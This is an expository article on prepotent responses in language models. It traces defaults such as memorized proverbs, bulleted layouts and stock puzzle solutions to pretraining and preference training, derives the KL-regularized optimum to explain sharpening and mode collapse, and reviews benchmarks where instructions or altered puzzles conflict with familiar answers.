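# Pretraining memorization and post-training habits as sources of prepotent responses in language models

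## Prepotent responses and the training stages that produce them

A prepotent response is one that a person, animal or machine gives by default and must suppress when the task calls for a different one. The term comes from psychology, where the usual example is the Stroop task. Participants see the name of one colour printed in another, such as the word "red" in blue ink, and have to name the ink colour. The correct answer is "blue", but years of practice have made reading the word easier. People are slower and make more errors on these items than when they name the colour of plain rectangles. Jahanshahi (2013), in *Effects of deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, describes prepotent responses as strong habits that people carry out quickly and with little thought.

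Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have defaults too. A model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and it builds an answer by picking one token after another. A response is prepotent for a model when it keeps a high probability even though the user has asked for something else. Text versions of the Stroop task don't measure reaction time, but they do measure errors. In *CogBattery* (2026), a set of psychological tests for people and models, models made far more errors than people when word and colour conflicted.

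The term "prepotent response" describes only behaviour and does not imply that a model feels and suppresses an urge, or has a faculty of self-control that sometimes fails. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) reports that language models have trouble ignoring irrelevant letters in a test of attention, but adds that their architecture is not analogous to human cognition. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) likewise borrows the Stroop design only as an analogy of method. Its prompts give a familiar word a temporary new meaning. In one item, "doctor" is redefined so that the correct continuation is "forest" instead of the familiar "hospital". A control version replaces "doctor" with the neutral word "class" and is otherwise identical, so the difference between the two versions measures interference from the old meaning. Prepotency comes in degrees, because a model can answer correctly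 and still assign "hospital" some extra probability.

Some default responses come from text that appears many times in the training data. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe a test of this called Memo Trap. In one example, the prompt asks for a quotation ending in "heavy" and then supplies the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". The correct continuation is "heavy", but the proverb ends in "fonder", and larger models generally favoured that ending more than smaller ones did.

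Other defaults don't come from a famous text. Suppose someone asks an assistant to explain a lease in two paragraphs, without bullet points, and the assistant replies with an introductory sentence and six bullet points. Only the layout is a default here, since the wording may be entirely new. The model most likely learned this layout later in training than it learned the proverb.

### What each stage of training rewards

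Pretraining is the first stage and uses by far the most text, mostly from the internet. At each position in the text, the model predicts the next token. Training then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its predictions) to give the actual next token a higher probability. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. Averaged over many occurrences of the same context, the penalty is lowest when *p* matches the frequency with which the token follows. If "fonder" came after "Absence makes the heart grow" in 97 cases out of 100, the best prediction would give "fonder" a probability of 97 per cent. Strictly speaking, pretraining uses no reward, but it favours whatever people actually wrote next, whether or not it is true or useful. The model at the end of this stage is called the base model.

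Pretraining also produces memorized continuations, which are verbatim or near-verbatim sequences, or stock solutions, that a model gives because they were frequent in its pretraining text. For example, a model may give the well-known answer to a riddle even when the riddle has been altered so that the answer no longer fits. McKenzie and colleagues explain that a model draws on both the information training has put into its weights and the information in the prompt, and that the two can contradict each other. An instruction to spoil a proverb should shift the model's prediction, but text in which someone asks for a spoiled proverb and gets one is presumably rare, so pretraining includes few examples of following such an instruction.

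Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, including their length, tone and layout. SFT uses the same calculation as pretraining, but on a much smaller collection of prompts with answers that the developer regards as good.

Preference optimization trains a language model on judgments of which answers are better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of the high-scoring ones, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. RLHF rewards whatever the reward model associates with approval. If raters tended to like answers with lists, then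 answers with lists get higher rewards, even when the user would rather not have one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a reward model. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed copy of the starting model. Any feature that appears more often in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones becomes more likely in the model's answers, whether or not the raters cared about it.

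Another method is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model makes many attempts at a math problem or programming task, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The reward depends only on correctness. In the simplest versions, every token of a successful attempt gets the same credit, so training reinforces incidental phrases along with the reasoning that led to the answer.

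A behaviour that any of these later methods made more probable is a trained habit, even if the base model already favoured it. The bullet points are one example. Another is mode collapse, also called diversity collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few responses where many would be valid. An assistant that tells the same joke whenever someone asks for one is still following the request. The joke becomes a prepotent response in the full sense when the user asks for a different one and the assistant repeats it. It may also be a memorized continuation if it was common on the web, so both labels can apply to the same output.

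### Repetition and reward in psychology

Psychologists have long distinguished responses strengthened by repetition from those strengthened by reward. Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, stated a law for each. Under his law of exercise, the more often an animal makes a response in a situation, the more firmly the two become connected. Under his law of effect, responses that bring satisfaction become more likely to recur, and responses that bring discomfort become less likely. He illustrated the law of effect with a cat in a box whose door opens some time after the cat turns a button. The cat soon forms the habit if the delay is one second, but almost certainly never does if it is five hundred seconds. *Habits without values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) turned the older idea of exercise into a computational model in which habits develop as recently taken actions are strengthened,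 without any record of outcomes. In language models, the proverb looks like a case of exercise, since it appeared many times in the training data, and the bullet points look like a case of effect, since they earned approval.

The parallel is loose, however, partly because Thorndike himself gave up much of the law of exercise. *After the Puzzle Boxes* (Hearst, 1999) recounts how he asked blindfolded volunteers to draw hundreds of four-inch lines without feedback. The lengths they drew most often at the start did not become more frequent, and the drawings did not generally become more uniform. People improved when he told them how long each line was. Thorndike admitted, "I was wrong," and concluded that exercise matters little except as an occasion for the law of effect to operate.

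Recent experiments have partly revived the idea that repetition itself forms habits. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, instructed people to choose some options more often than others in a task with no external reward, and the more frequent choices became more habitual. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* likewise finds, by modelling people's responses, that habits grow through repetition only. The "model-free" account, set out in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, instead treats a habit as a stored estimate of how much reward an action has brought in the past. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, needed both repetition and learned reward value to explain the choices of about 700 people,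 and found that people also valued an option more highly after choosing it repeatedly. If repetition can raise value, Thorndike's two laws are less distinct than his wording suggests.

The match with training is also imperfect. Thorndike's law of exercise concerns responses that the animal itself has made, whereas a model in pretraining predicts what people wrote. That is closer to imitation, and Thorndike doubted that seeing another's act creates a connection by itself, because he could find no proven case. Pretraining also combines repetition with feedback, since it corrects the model's prediction at every token using the actual text. In this respect the model is like the volunteers who were told how long their lines were.

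Post-training does not always rely on reward. SFT is imitation, as pretraining is. Anthropic trained one of the model series in *Inverse Scaling* to reproduce the output its language model gave when prompted to act as a helpful, harmless and honest chatbot, and that step used no human scoring. OpenAI fine-tuned its FeedME series on model-written samples that human evaluators had rated highly, so the model learned by imitation, but reward determined what it imitated. Equating pretraining with exercise and post-training with effect would therefore misclassify both series.

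In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe two controllers side by side, one that computes expected value and one that repeats whatever the agent has often done. In their simulation, action A produces a reward half the time and action B never does, and after 1,000 trials the probabilities swap. The value-based controller soon learns to favour B, but the habit controller keeps favouring A until the agent has chosen B consistently for a good while. The habit controller copies every past action, including those chosen for their reward, so a calculated choice can become a habit.

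*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2023) derives a similar division from a single objective. Its agent maximizes reward minus two penalties, one for the complexity of a default policy and one for deviating from that default. When the agent was trained on the Stroop task, the default policy learned to ignore the cue for whether to read the word or name the colour, and it read the word. A second network overrode it when the cue required. A language model ordinarily has no such pair of controllers. Pretraining and post-training change the same weights, and although RLHF also penalizes deviation from a reference model, that reference is a frozen earlier copy that is not used when the finished model answers a user.

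Even the standard laboratory test for habit does not transfer to language models. Experimenters call an action habitual if an animal keeps performing it after the outcome has lost its value, for instance because the animal is no longer hungry. A deployed model normally receives no reward as it answers, so there is no outcome to devalue, and the test cannot distinguish a proverb memorized in pretraining from a habit of writing bulleted lists learned in post-training.

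### Origin, representation and intervention

Discussions of prepotent responses tend to conflate three questions: which training stage produced a response, whether the model represents memorized continuations and trained habits differently, and whether the two respond to different interventions. Knowing which stage produced a response does not establish how the model represents it or what will override it.

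Researchers can study where a prepotent response comes from by comparing checkpoints of the same model from successive training stages. Both pretraining and post-training may contribute. For example, bulleted lists were common on web pages before anyone trained an assistant, and post-training may have strengthened a preference for them that the base model already had. This kind of change, in which already probable responses become even more probable, is called sharpening.

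Representation concerns the network's weights and the intermediate values it computes. Fine-tuning could reuse mechanisms that pretraining built or add new ones, and either could produce the same visible behaviour. Research on humans gives some reason to be cautious about inferring a common mechanism from a common label. Nebe and colleagues gave the same participants six laboratory tasks that psychologists had used or designed to measure habit, and found no evidence that the tasks measured an overlapping tendency.

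What overrides a response is a separate question, which has to be tested by rewording the instruction, adding examples or background to the prompt, or training the model further. Two tests in *Inverse Scaling* suggest that learning to follow instructions does not always weaken a default from pretraining. In one, the model had to copy a sentence exactly, including a typing error, and larger models more often corrected the error. This trend was stronger in the RLHF and FeedME series, which had training meant to make them better assistants. In the other, the model had to break off an alternating pattern of symbols with an unexpected ending, and the only larger models to score above zero were FeedME and GPT-4 models. Both defaults plausibly come from next-token prediction, but later training was associated with worse results on the copying test and possibly better results on the pattern test.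 The improvement is uncertain because GPT-4 also differed from the other models in scale, and McKenzie and colleagues could not separate the effect of size from that of fine-tuning.

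## What the mathematics of preference training predicts

RLHF and DPO optimize the same objective, which has an exact mathematical solution. This solution determines each answer's probability after training from its reward and its probability before training. For idealized training, it predicts which defaults grow stronger, which new ones appear and when an instruction can override them.

### The optimum of reward with a penalty

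Let x be the prompt, including any instruction in it, and y a complete answer. The model being trained, π, gives each answer a probability π(y | x). The starting model, π_ref, is called the reference. The reward r(x, y) is a number that scores y as an answer to x. Preference training looks for the π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over answers sampled from π. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from the reference. It is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x), again over answers sampled from π, and it is zero only if the two models assign the same probability to every answer. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

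The derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) begins by putting both terms under one average and dividing by β, which does not change where the maximum lies. The quantity to maximize is now the average of

log [π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)] − log π(y | x)

The product in square brackets is not yet a probability, because its values over all possible answers need not add up to 1. Dividing it by their sum, Z(x), gives a proper distribution:

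π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

With this substitution, the quantity to maximize becomes log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*). Training can't change Z(x), which depends only on the reference and the reward. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality), so the quantity is largest when π = π*.

The optimum multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. *Lecture 10* of the RLHF Book calls this distribution the "reward-tilted reference". DPO has the same optimum because its derivation solves this equation for r.

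Z(x) cancels when one answer's probability is divided by another's. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, build their analysis on the resulting equation for two answers a and b:

log [π*(a)/π*(b)] = log [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β

Training multiplies the odds between two answers by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards, so answers with equal rewards keep the odds they had under the reference model. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes an answer more than 10^43 times likelier than one that was equally probable under the reference.

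### How a taste for the familiar sharpens the base model

So far, equally good answers keep their old proportions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that in practice they don't, because raters have a typicality bias: given two answers of equal quality, they tend to prefer the more familiar and predictable one. The hypothesis draws on psychological findings that people like what they have met often and judge easily processed text to be truer and better. Zhang and colleagues use the base model's log-probability as a measure of typicality and write the reward as

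r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, α is the weight that raters give to typicality, and ε(x) is noise that is the same for every answer to a prompt and therefore cancels. Putting this reward into the optimum turns the typicality term into exp((α/β) · log π_ref), which equals π_ref raised to the power α/β. Together with the π_ref already in the formula, this gives

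π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The sign ∝ means "equal after rescaling". Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, and raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 gives likely answers a larger share of the total probability. The effect resembles sampling at a lower temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is), except that it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens.

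The KL penalty has one part that favours spreading probability widely and another that favours answers that are likely under the reference model. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) separates the two parts so that each can be controlled individually. In the standard objective both have weight β, so equally rewarded answers keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. Typicality bias adds α to the weight of the second part only, and γ is the ratio of the second weight to the first, (β + α)/β.

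Suppose a base model, asked for a joke, tells one of three jokes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and raters find all three equally funny. Raising these probabilities to the power γ = 3 gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.16. Dividing by that sum gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, so the model tells the first joke more often even though raters didn't prefer it.

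This joke is a trained habit, but pretraining determined which joke it would be. Some trained habits are therefore sharpened pretraining patterns.

### How strong the bias is

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer separately for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and computed how probable each answer was under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then used a regression to predict which answer in each pair had the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. If one answer was one standard deviation more typical than the other, its odds of having the higher helpfulness rating were multiplied by 1.42 to 1.47. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates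 of α fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

They also tested five base models on four other preference datasets. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 54 to 62% of pairs. This check is weaker because it did not hold correctness constant. GPT-4 supplied the judgments in one of the datasets, so the pattern there is not evidence about human taste.

The HelpSteer result is good evidence that raters' choices correlate with typicality, but it is less clear that raters prefer typicality itself. Two equally correct answers can differ in usefulness, and a clearly organized answer may be both more helpful and more probable under the base model. The regression would then attribute the effect of helpfulness to typicality.

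The estimates also can't be put directly into the formula for γ, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, an α of 0.57 on the first scale is 0.0057 on the second. That would make γ about 1.06 at β = 0.1, 1.6 at β = 0.01 and 6.7 at β = 0.001. These converted values are not published estimates, and they assume that the reward model reproduces the raters' bias on the same scale. The γ of 3 in the joke example is therefore an illustration. A weak KL penalty could produce it, but the HelpSteer data do not show that typical training does.

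### Sharpened, installed and suppressed responses

Reward differences can make a rare answer the most likely one, as well as sharpen the distribution. For example, an answer might start at a probability of 0.01, with all other answers earning equal rewards. If we ignore typicality (γ = 1) and give the rare answer a reward advantage of 7β, its odds rise from 1:99 by a factor of exp(7), or about 1,100, to 11:1, a probability of about 92 per cent. The necessary advantage is 0.7 on the reward scale at β = 0.1, and only 0.007 at β = 0.001.

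Preference training installed this default: the base model could produce the answer but rarely did, and the reward explains why it now dominates. Typicality bias makes it harder for training to turn a rare answer into the default. If the base model gives the rare answer a probability of 0.01 and a single rival 0.99, the rare answer needs a reward advantage, excluding the typicality term, of 4.6β to become as likely as its rival when γ = 1 (no typicality bias), and 13.8β when γ = 3.

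Whether a better but rarer answer displaces a familiar one thus depends on β. GX-Chen and colleagues show this in a simulation with two good answers, a familiar one with a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, and a rarer one with a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the two are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In the simulation, the familiar answer was more likely after training at β = 0.15, and the rarer one was more likely at β = 0.10.

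Training can also suppress a default. Suppose a response has a base probability of 90 per cent and its reward is 5β lower than that of the alternative. Training lowers its odds from 9:1 to about 1:16, and its probability to 6 per cent. But a different prompt could make the response much more probable in the base model, for example by supplying the first lines of a poem the model has memorized. If the new base odds are 999:1, the same reward difference lowers them only to about 7:1, so the suppressed response is the default again.

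*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves from the formula that the optimum gives some probability to every response the reference could produce, and presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse. An answer with a probability of 10^−43 satisfies that condition, though no user will ever see it. GX-Chen and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same formula because they require every high-reward answer to have a high probability.

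These effects can contribute to the same habit. For example, typicality bias may have sharpened the base model's existing preference for bulleted lists, while raters also rewarded the lists for being easier to read.

### What an instruction can do

The same formula yields a prediction about instructions. It is an inference from the mathematics, not a published finding. Let d be the default response and a the response that the instruction asks for. Then

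log [π*(d | x)/π*(a | x)] = γ · log [π_ref(d | x)/π_ref(a | x)] + [r_true(x, d) − r_true(x, a)]/β

The prompt x includes the instruction, so the base odds on the right-hand side are conditioned on it. Training therefore multiplies the instruction's effect on the base model's log-odds by γ.

A base model completing the proverb "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" might give odds of 9:1 for "fonder" over "heavy", but only 1:2 when instructed to end it with "heavy". If both endings earn equal true reward, training with γ = 3 cubes these odds. Without the instruction, they rise to 729:1, which makes the trained model seem far more rigid. With the instruction, they fall to 1:8, so the probability of "fonder" drops from one in three to one in nine, and the model follows the instruction more often than it did before training.

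Sharpening raises the odds of whichever response is more likely once the model has read the whole prompt. If the instruction had lowered the base odds only to 2:1, training would have raised them to 8:1, and the instruction would have failed more often than before training.

A reward bonus of 4β for the default, given regardless of the instruction, multiplies the odds by exp(4), or about 55, and turns 1:8 into about 7:1. The default then appears 87 per cent of the time despite the instruction. Any bonus above 2.1β would put the default ahead. Such a bonus is hard to imagine for a proverb, but for layout it could come from a reward model that favours bulleted lists even when the user asks for plain paragraphs.

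A reward that depends on the instruction has the opposite effect. Raters who see the request for paragraphs will presumably mark down a list, which makes the last term negative and weakens the default further. Any instruction that already overrode a default in the base model should still override it if training has only sharpened that default, but may fail if the reward favors the default regardless of the instruction. The mathematics therefore does not predict that trained habits are always harder to override than memorized text.

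This depends on an assumption about raters. The model of Zhang and colleagues measures typicality given the whole prompt, so "heavy" counts as the more typical ending when the prompt includes the instruction. But a rater might find "fonder" familiar whatever the prompt asks for. The typicality term would then keep the original odds of 9:1. With α/β = 2, it would multiply the instructed odds of 1:2 by 9 squared, or 81, favoring "fonder" by about 40:1. Typicality bias alone could then override the instruction. The HelpSteer estimate pools many kinds of prompts and does not show which assumption is closer to the truth.

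### Accounts that blame the algorithm

Typicality bias is a flaw in the data, but *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that the training method would narrow a model's answers even if the data were perfect. In its view, a model should offer answers in the proportions in which people prefer them. If 70 per cent of people prefer coffee to tea as a suggested drink, the model should suggest coffee 70 per cent of the time. The KL penalty prevents this because it brings in the reference model's own preference. At β = 1, if the reference model suggests coffee 80 per cent of the time and the reward exactly matches the 70 per cent preference, the trained model will suggest coffee about 90 per cent of the time.

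A sufficiently lopsided reference model can outweigh the majority's preference. If it suggests coffee 99 per cent of the time, the trained model will still do so more than 98 per cent of the time even when 60 per cent of people prefer tea. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which minority preferences almost disappear, preference collapse. When they compared random pairs of answers using Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B as reference models, each model usually gave nearly all the probability to one answer. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since each additional token lowers an answer's probability. Stopping training early reduces the distortion but can't remove it, because the training target is itself distorted.

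The proposed remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety. The simplest version made OPT-1.3B's text unreadable, raising its perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable each token is) above 2,300, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Removing the penalty weakens the influence of the reference model, which supplies grammar and sense as well as bias. A second version applies the bonus only to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model. It kept the text readable and brought Llama-2-7B's choices closer to the reward model's preferences, lowering the measured divergence from 2.23 to 1.57.

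GX-Chen and colleagues also attribute the problem to the objective, but mainly to a small β, which makes the model almost always choose the higher-reward answer even when rewards differ only slightly, and to equal rewards, which preserve any imbalance in the reference model. A rare correct proof that earns the same reward as a common one remains less likely, however small β is. They correct this by raising the reward of rare good answers just enough to cancel the imbalance, and report gains in both quality and diversity for language models and for models that design molecules.

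If the rewards are equal and raters have no typicality bias, however, the optimal policy is as concentrated as the base model, and the three jokes keep their probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The formula predicts sharpening only if the rewards differ or raters favour familiar text.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer another explanation, based on the course of training instead of its endpoint. When training maximizes only average reward, a model tries likely answers more often, so those answers receive larger updates. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and wrong answers make up the rest. Both correct answers beat the average reward by the same amount, but the first receives an update twice as large, so its lead grows. In a simulated grid with four equally good destinations, a model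 trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, settled on one. Dividing each reward by how often the model reached that destination led it to reach all four.

Such collapse depends on the rewards and the KL penalty, so Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling it inevitable. In their equation, the change in an answer's probability depends on the difference between its reward and the model's average reward. If all available answers earn the same reward, that difference is zero and the probabilities change only through random drift from sampling. A KL penalty also pulls the probabilities back towards those of the reference model. Their mechanism is most relevant where many answers are wrong and the penalty is weak or absent, as in some training on math problems.

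These explanations are compatible, and Zhang and colleagues present theirs as an addition to the algorithmic ones. A better algorithm would not correct the bias in a reward. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), even a perfectly estimated preference reward can preserve typicality bias, and collecting more preference data does not help. The paper also reports that some models produce more varied output than their target data on some tasks, so mode collapse is not guaranteed.

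### Where the idealization fails

Real training stops well short of the optimum. A developer runs a limited number of steps, and training rewards only answers that the model generates. An answer with a tiny base probability may never come up, so training may fail to make it the most likely answer even when the formula predicts that it should be.

The usual software may not train the model toward this optimum. Computing exact KL divergences over whole answers takes too much computation, so programs estimate them from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that several common ways of doing this, including the one that GRPO made popular, push the model in the wrong direction on average. In one tested variant, the penalty has no effect on the weights on average, so the β in the settings file does not do what the formula assumes. Some developers drop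 the penalty entirely, as in the reinforcement learning stage of the open model family Olmo 3. The formula for π* does not apply when β = 0.

The formula also assumes that training can set the odds for one prompt without affecting any other. But a neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, so rewarding lists in answers to one kind of question may produce lists elsewhere, including in answers to people who asked for no lists. An indiscriminate bonus like the one in the layout example could therefore arise even if every rater respected every instruction.

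Zhang and colleagues use the base model as π_ref, both as the measure of typicality and as the starting point for preference training. But developers usually start from a model that has already gone through SFT. In that case, the optimum is the SFT model's probability times the base model's probability to the power α/β, times the reward factor, so preference training sharpens a distribution that is partly a product of earlier post-training.

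Some observed effects are also too large to explain easily by mild sharpening. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports tests in which every option should have been equally likely, yet the models gave the same option in more than 94 per cent of calls. On some items the gap in log-probability exceeded 14, or odds of more than a million to one. If the base model had favoured that option by 2:1, γ would have to be about 20 to produce such a gap. A strong reward difference or SFT seems a more natural explanation, unless the base model already strongly favoured that option.

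The formula doesn't apply to SFT, which has no reward and no β. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that SFT minimizes the divergence in the other direction, from the example answers to the model. As in pretraining, the optimum is the distribution of the examples, whatever the base model did. SFT can therefore create or suppress a default even if no one preferred one answer to another.

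This is a large omission. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared checkpoints of Olmo 3 and found that SFT reduced variety in meaning more than any other stage in both model lines that included it. In the line trained to reason at length before answering, SFT removed 62 per cent of the base model's diversity and DPO only another 4 per cent.

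## Tests that set an instruction against memorized text and familiar puzzles

Preference training starts from the defaults that a model already has. Researchers measure the strength of those defaults with prompts whose familiar answer is wrong, such as a proverb that needs a new ending or a well-known puzzle with one altered condition. In nearly all of these tests, models give the familiar answer too often. It is less clear what reduces these errors and whether pretraining alone causes them.

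### Memo Trap

The proverb about absence comes from Memo Trap, one of 11 winners among 99 entries in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. Its 936 items follow the same pattern, each with two endings such as "heavy" and "fonder". McKenzie and colleagues computed the probability the model gave to each ending and rescaled the two to add up to 1. An item counts as correct if the instructed ending gets the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. People who checked a sample of the items agreed with the intended answer every time.

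In most model series, accuracy fell steadily as training compute grew. Meta's OPT and Google's PaLM improved slightly at their largest sizes, but both scored above chance at their smallest size and below chance at their largest. GPT-4 scored below chance with and without RLHF, and the version without it did worse than every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues received the GPT-4 results privately and knew little else about the two versions.

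"Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better" suggests that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. Results on Redefine, a winning task in the Inverse Scaling Prize, fit this explanation. One item redefines π as 462 and then asks for the first digit of π. In every model series tested, the largest model scored lower on Redefine than the smallest.

These results date from 2023, and Memo Trap compares only the probabilities of two fixed endings. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often a current assistant, which may reason at length before it answers, would complete the proverb in the usual way.

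### Likely and unlikely answers

A default can interfere even when the prompt contains no famous text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks with one right answer, such as decoding a cipher or reversing a list of words. They predicted that a model trained to predict the next word would do better when the right answer was likely text, even though the procedure is the same either way. GPT-4 reversed 97 per cent of lists correctly when the result was a likely sentence, but 53 per cent when it was an unlikely one. On a simple cipher, its accuracy was 51 per cent for likely answers and 13 per cent for unlikely ones.

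The errors are often fluent. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. When GPT-4 was given the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." enciphered with a shift of 12, it decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It decoded the same sentence correctly when the shift was 13. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12, so the frequency of the task matters as well as the probability of the answer.

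A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of these tests on a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to work through problems step by step before answering. The new model did far better, but its accuracy on the shift cipher still fell from 92 per cent for the most likely answers to 47 per cent for the least likely. This gap of 45 percentage points was larger than GPT-4's 38, but smaller in relative terms. GPT-4 was only a quarter as accurate on unlikely answers as on likely ones, while o1 was about half as accurate.

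The effect of task frequency shrank more clearly. Earlier models were much worse at some rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. With o1, accuracy was 99.9 per cent for second letters and 100 per cent for first letters. A difference returned on harder tasks. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse.

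OpenAI hides o1's reasoning but reports its length in tokens. On all four tasks in which McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of the answer, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. It also used far more tokens for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, although its accuracy was nearly identical. A model can therefore score equally well on two versions of a task but need more reasoning to override its default on one of them.

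### Puzzles with one altered condition

A model's default response to a familiar puzzle is a whole solution method. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) built RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language benchmark of 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems. Each pair has a familiar problem, mostly at elementary-school level, and a version that looks almost the same but needs a different solution. Annotators had to change more than the numbers, because models handle changed numbers well.

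In one of the original problems, a boat that travels at 15 km/h in still water takes 8 hours to sail downstream from A to B. The current flows at 3 km/h, and the solver must find how long the return trip takes. The boat sails downstream at 15 + 3 = 18 km/h, so the distance is 144 km. It returns at 15 − 3 = 12 km/h, so the trip back takes 12 hours.

In the altered version, the boat spends the 8 hours drifting from A to B. A drifting boat moves only as fast as the current, so the distance is 3 × 8 = 24 km, and the return trip at 12 km/h takes 2 hours. OpenAI's o1 still added the boat's own speed, which gave a distance of 144 km and an answer of 12 hours. It made the same mistake when "floating" replaced "drifting", but detected the change when the prompt used both words. This suggests that o1 could interpret "drifting" correctly, but that a single word was too weak a cue to override the standard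 method.

o1 scored 86 per cent on the original text problems and 30 per cent on the altered versions. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, fell from 86 to 23 per cent, and the average loss across all the models was 52 points. Even with five tries at each altered problem, o1 solved only 43 per cent of them at least once.

Many of the image problems use famous optical illusions. Scores on these fell by an average of 35 points, but the drop varied widely between models. GPT-4.5 fell from 91 to 18 per cent, while Amazon's Nova-Pro fell only from 60 to 52. Yan and colleagues noticed that the OpenAI models with the largest drops were much more likely to name the illusion an image came from. Recognizing the source may have led these models to give the stock answer before examining the picture.

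*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants of them. The leading systems solved nearly all the originals. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 did best with 60 per cent, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 58 and Claude Sonnet 4 with 54. GPT-4o scored 30 per cent, and five open models scored between 22 and 50. These scores are not directly comparable with those on RoR-Bench, because the puzzles and the ways of altering them differ.

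### Riddles without a trick

The models in both puzzle benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because the group consists of a grandfather, his son and his grandson. In the look-alike version, they catch four fish and have one each, simply because there are four people.

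Each of the nine models answered every item ten times. On average, they were right 84.9 per cent of the time on the genuine riddles and 50.7 per cent on the look-alikes. In about 91 per cent of the errors on the look-alikes, the model invented a trick or a non-literal reading. A group of 100 people showed the reverse pattern, answering 50.5 per cent of the genuine riddles and 80.5 per cent of the look-alikes correctly.

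Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly adapted, with its accuracy falling only from 96 to 86 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell the most, from 98 to 35 per cent. Gemini looked for a trick in about 3 per cent of its answers to the look-alikes, while every other model did so in more than a third.

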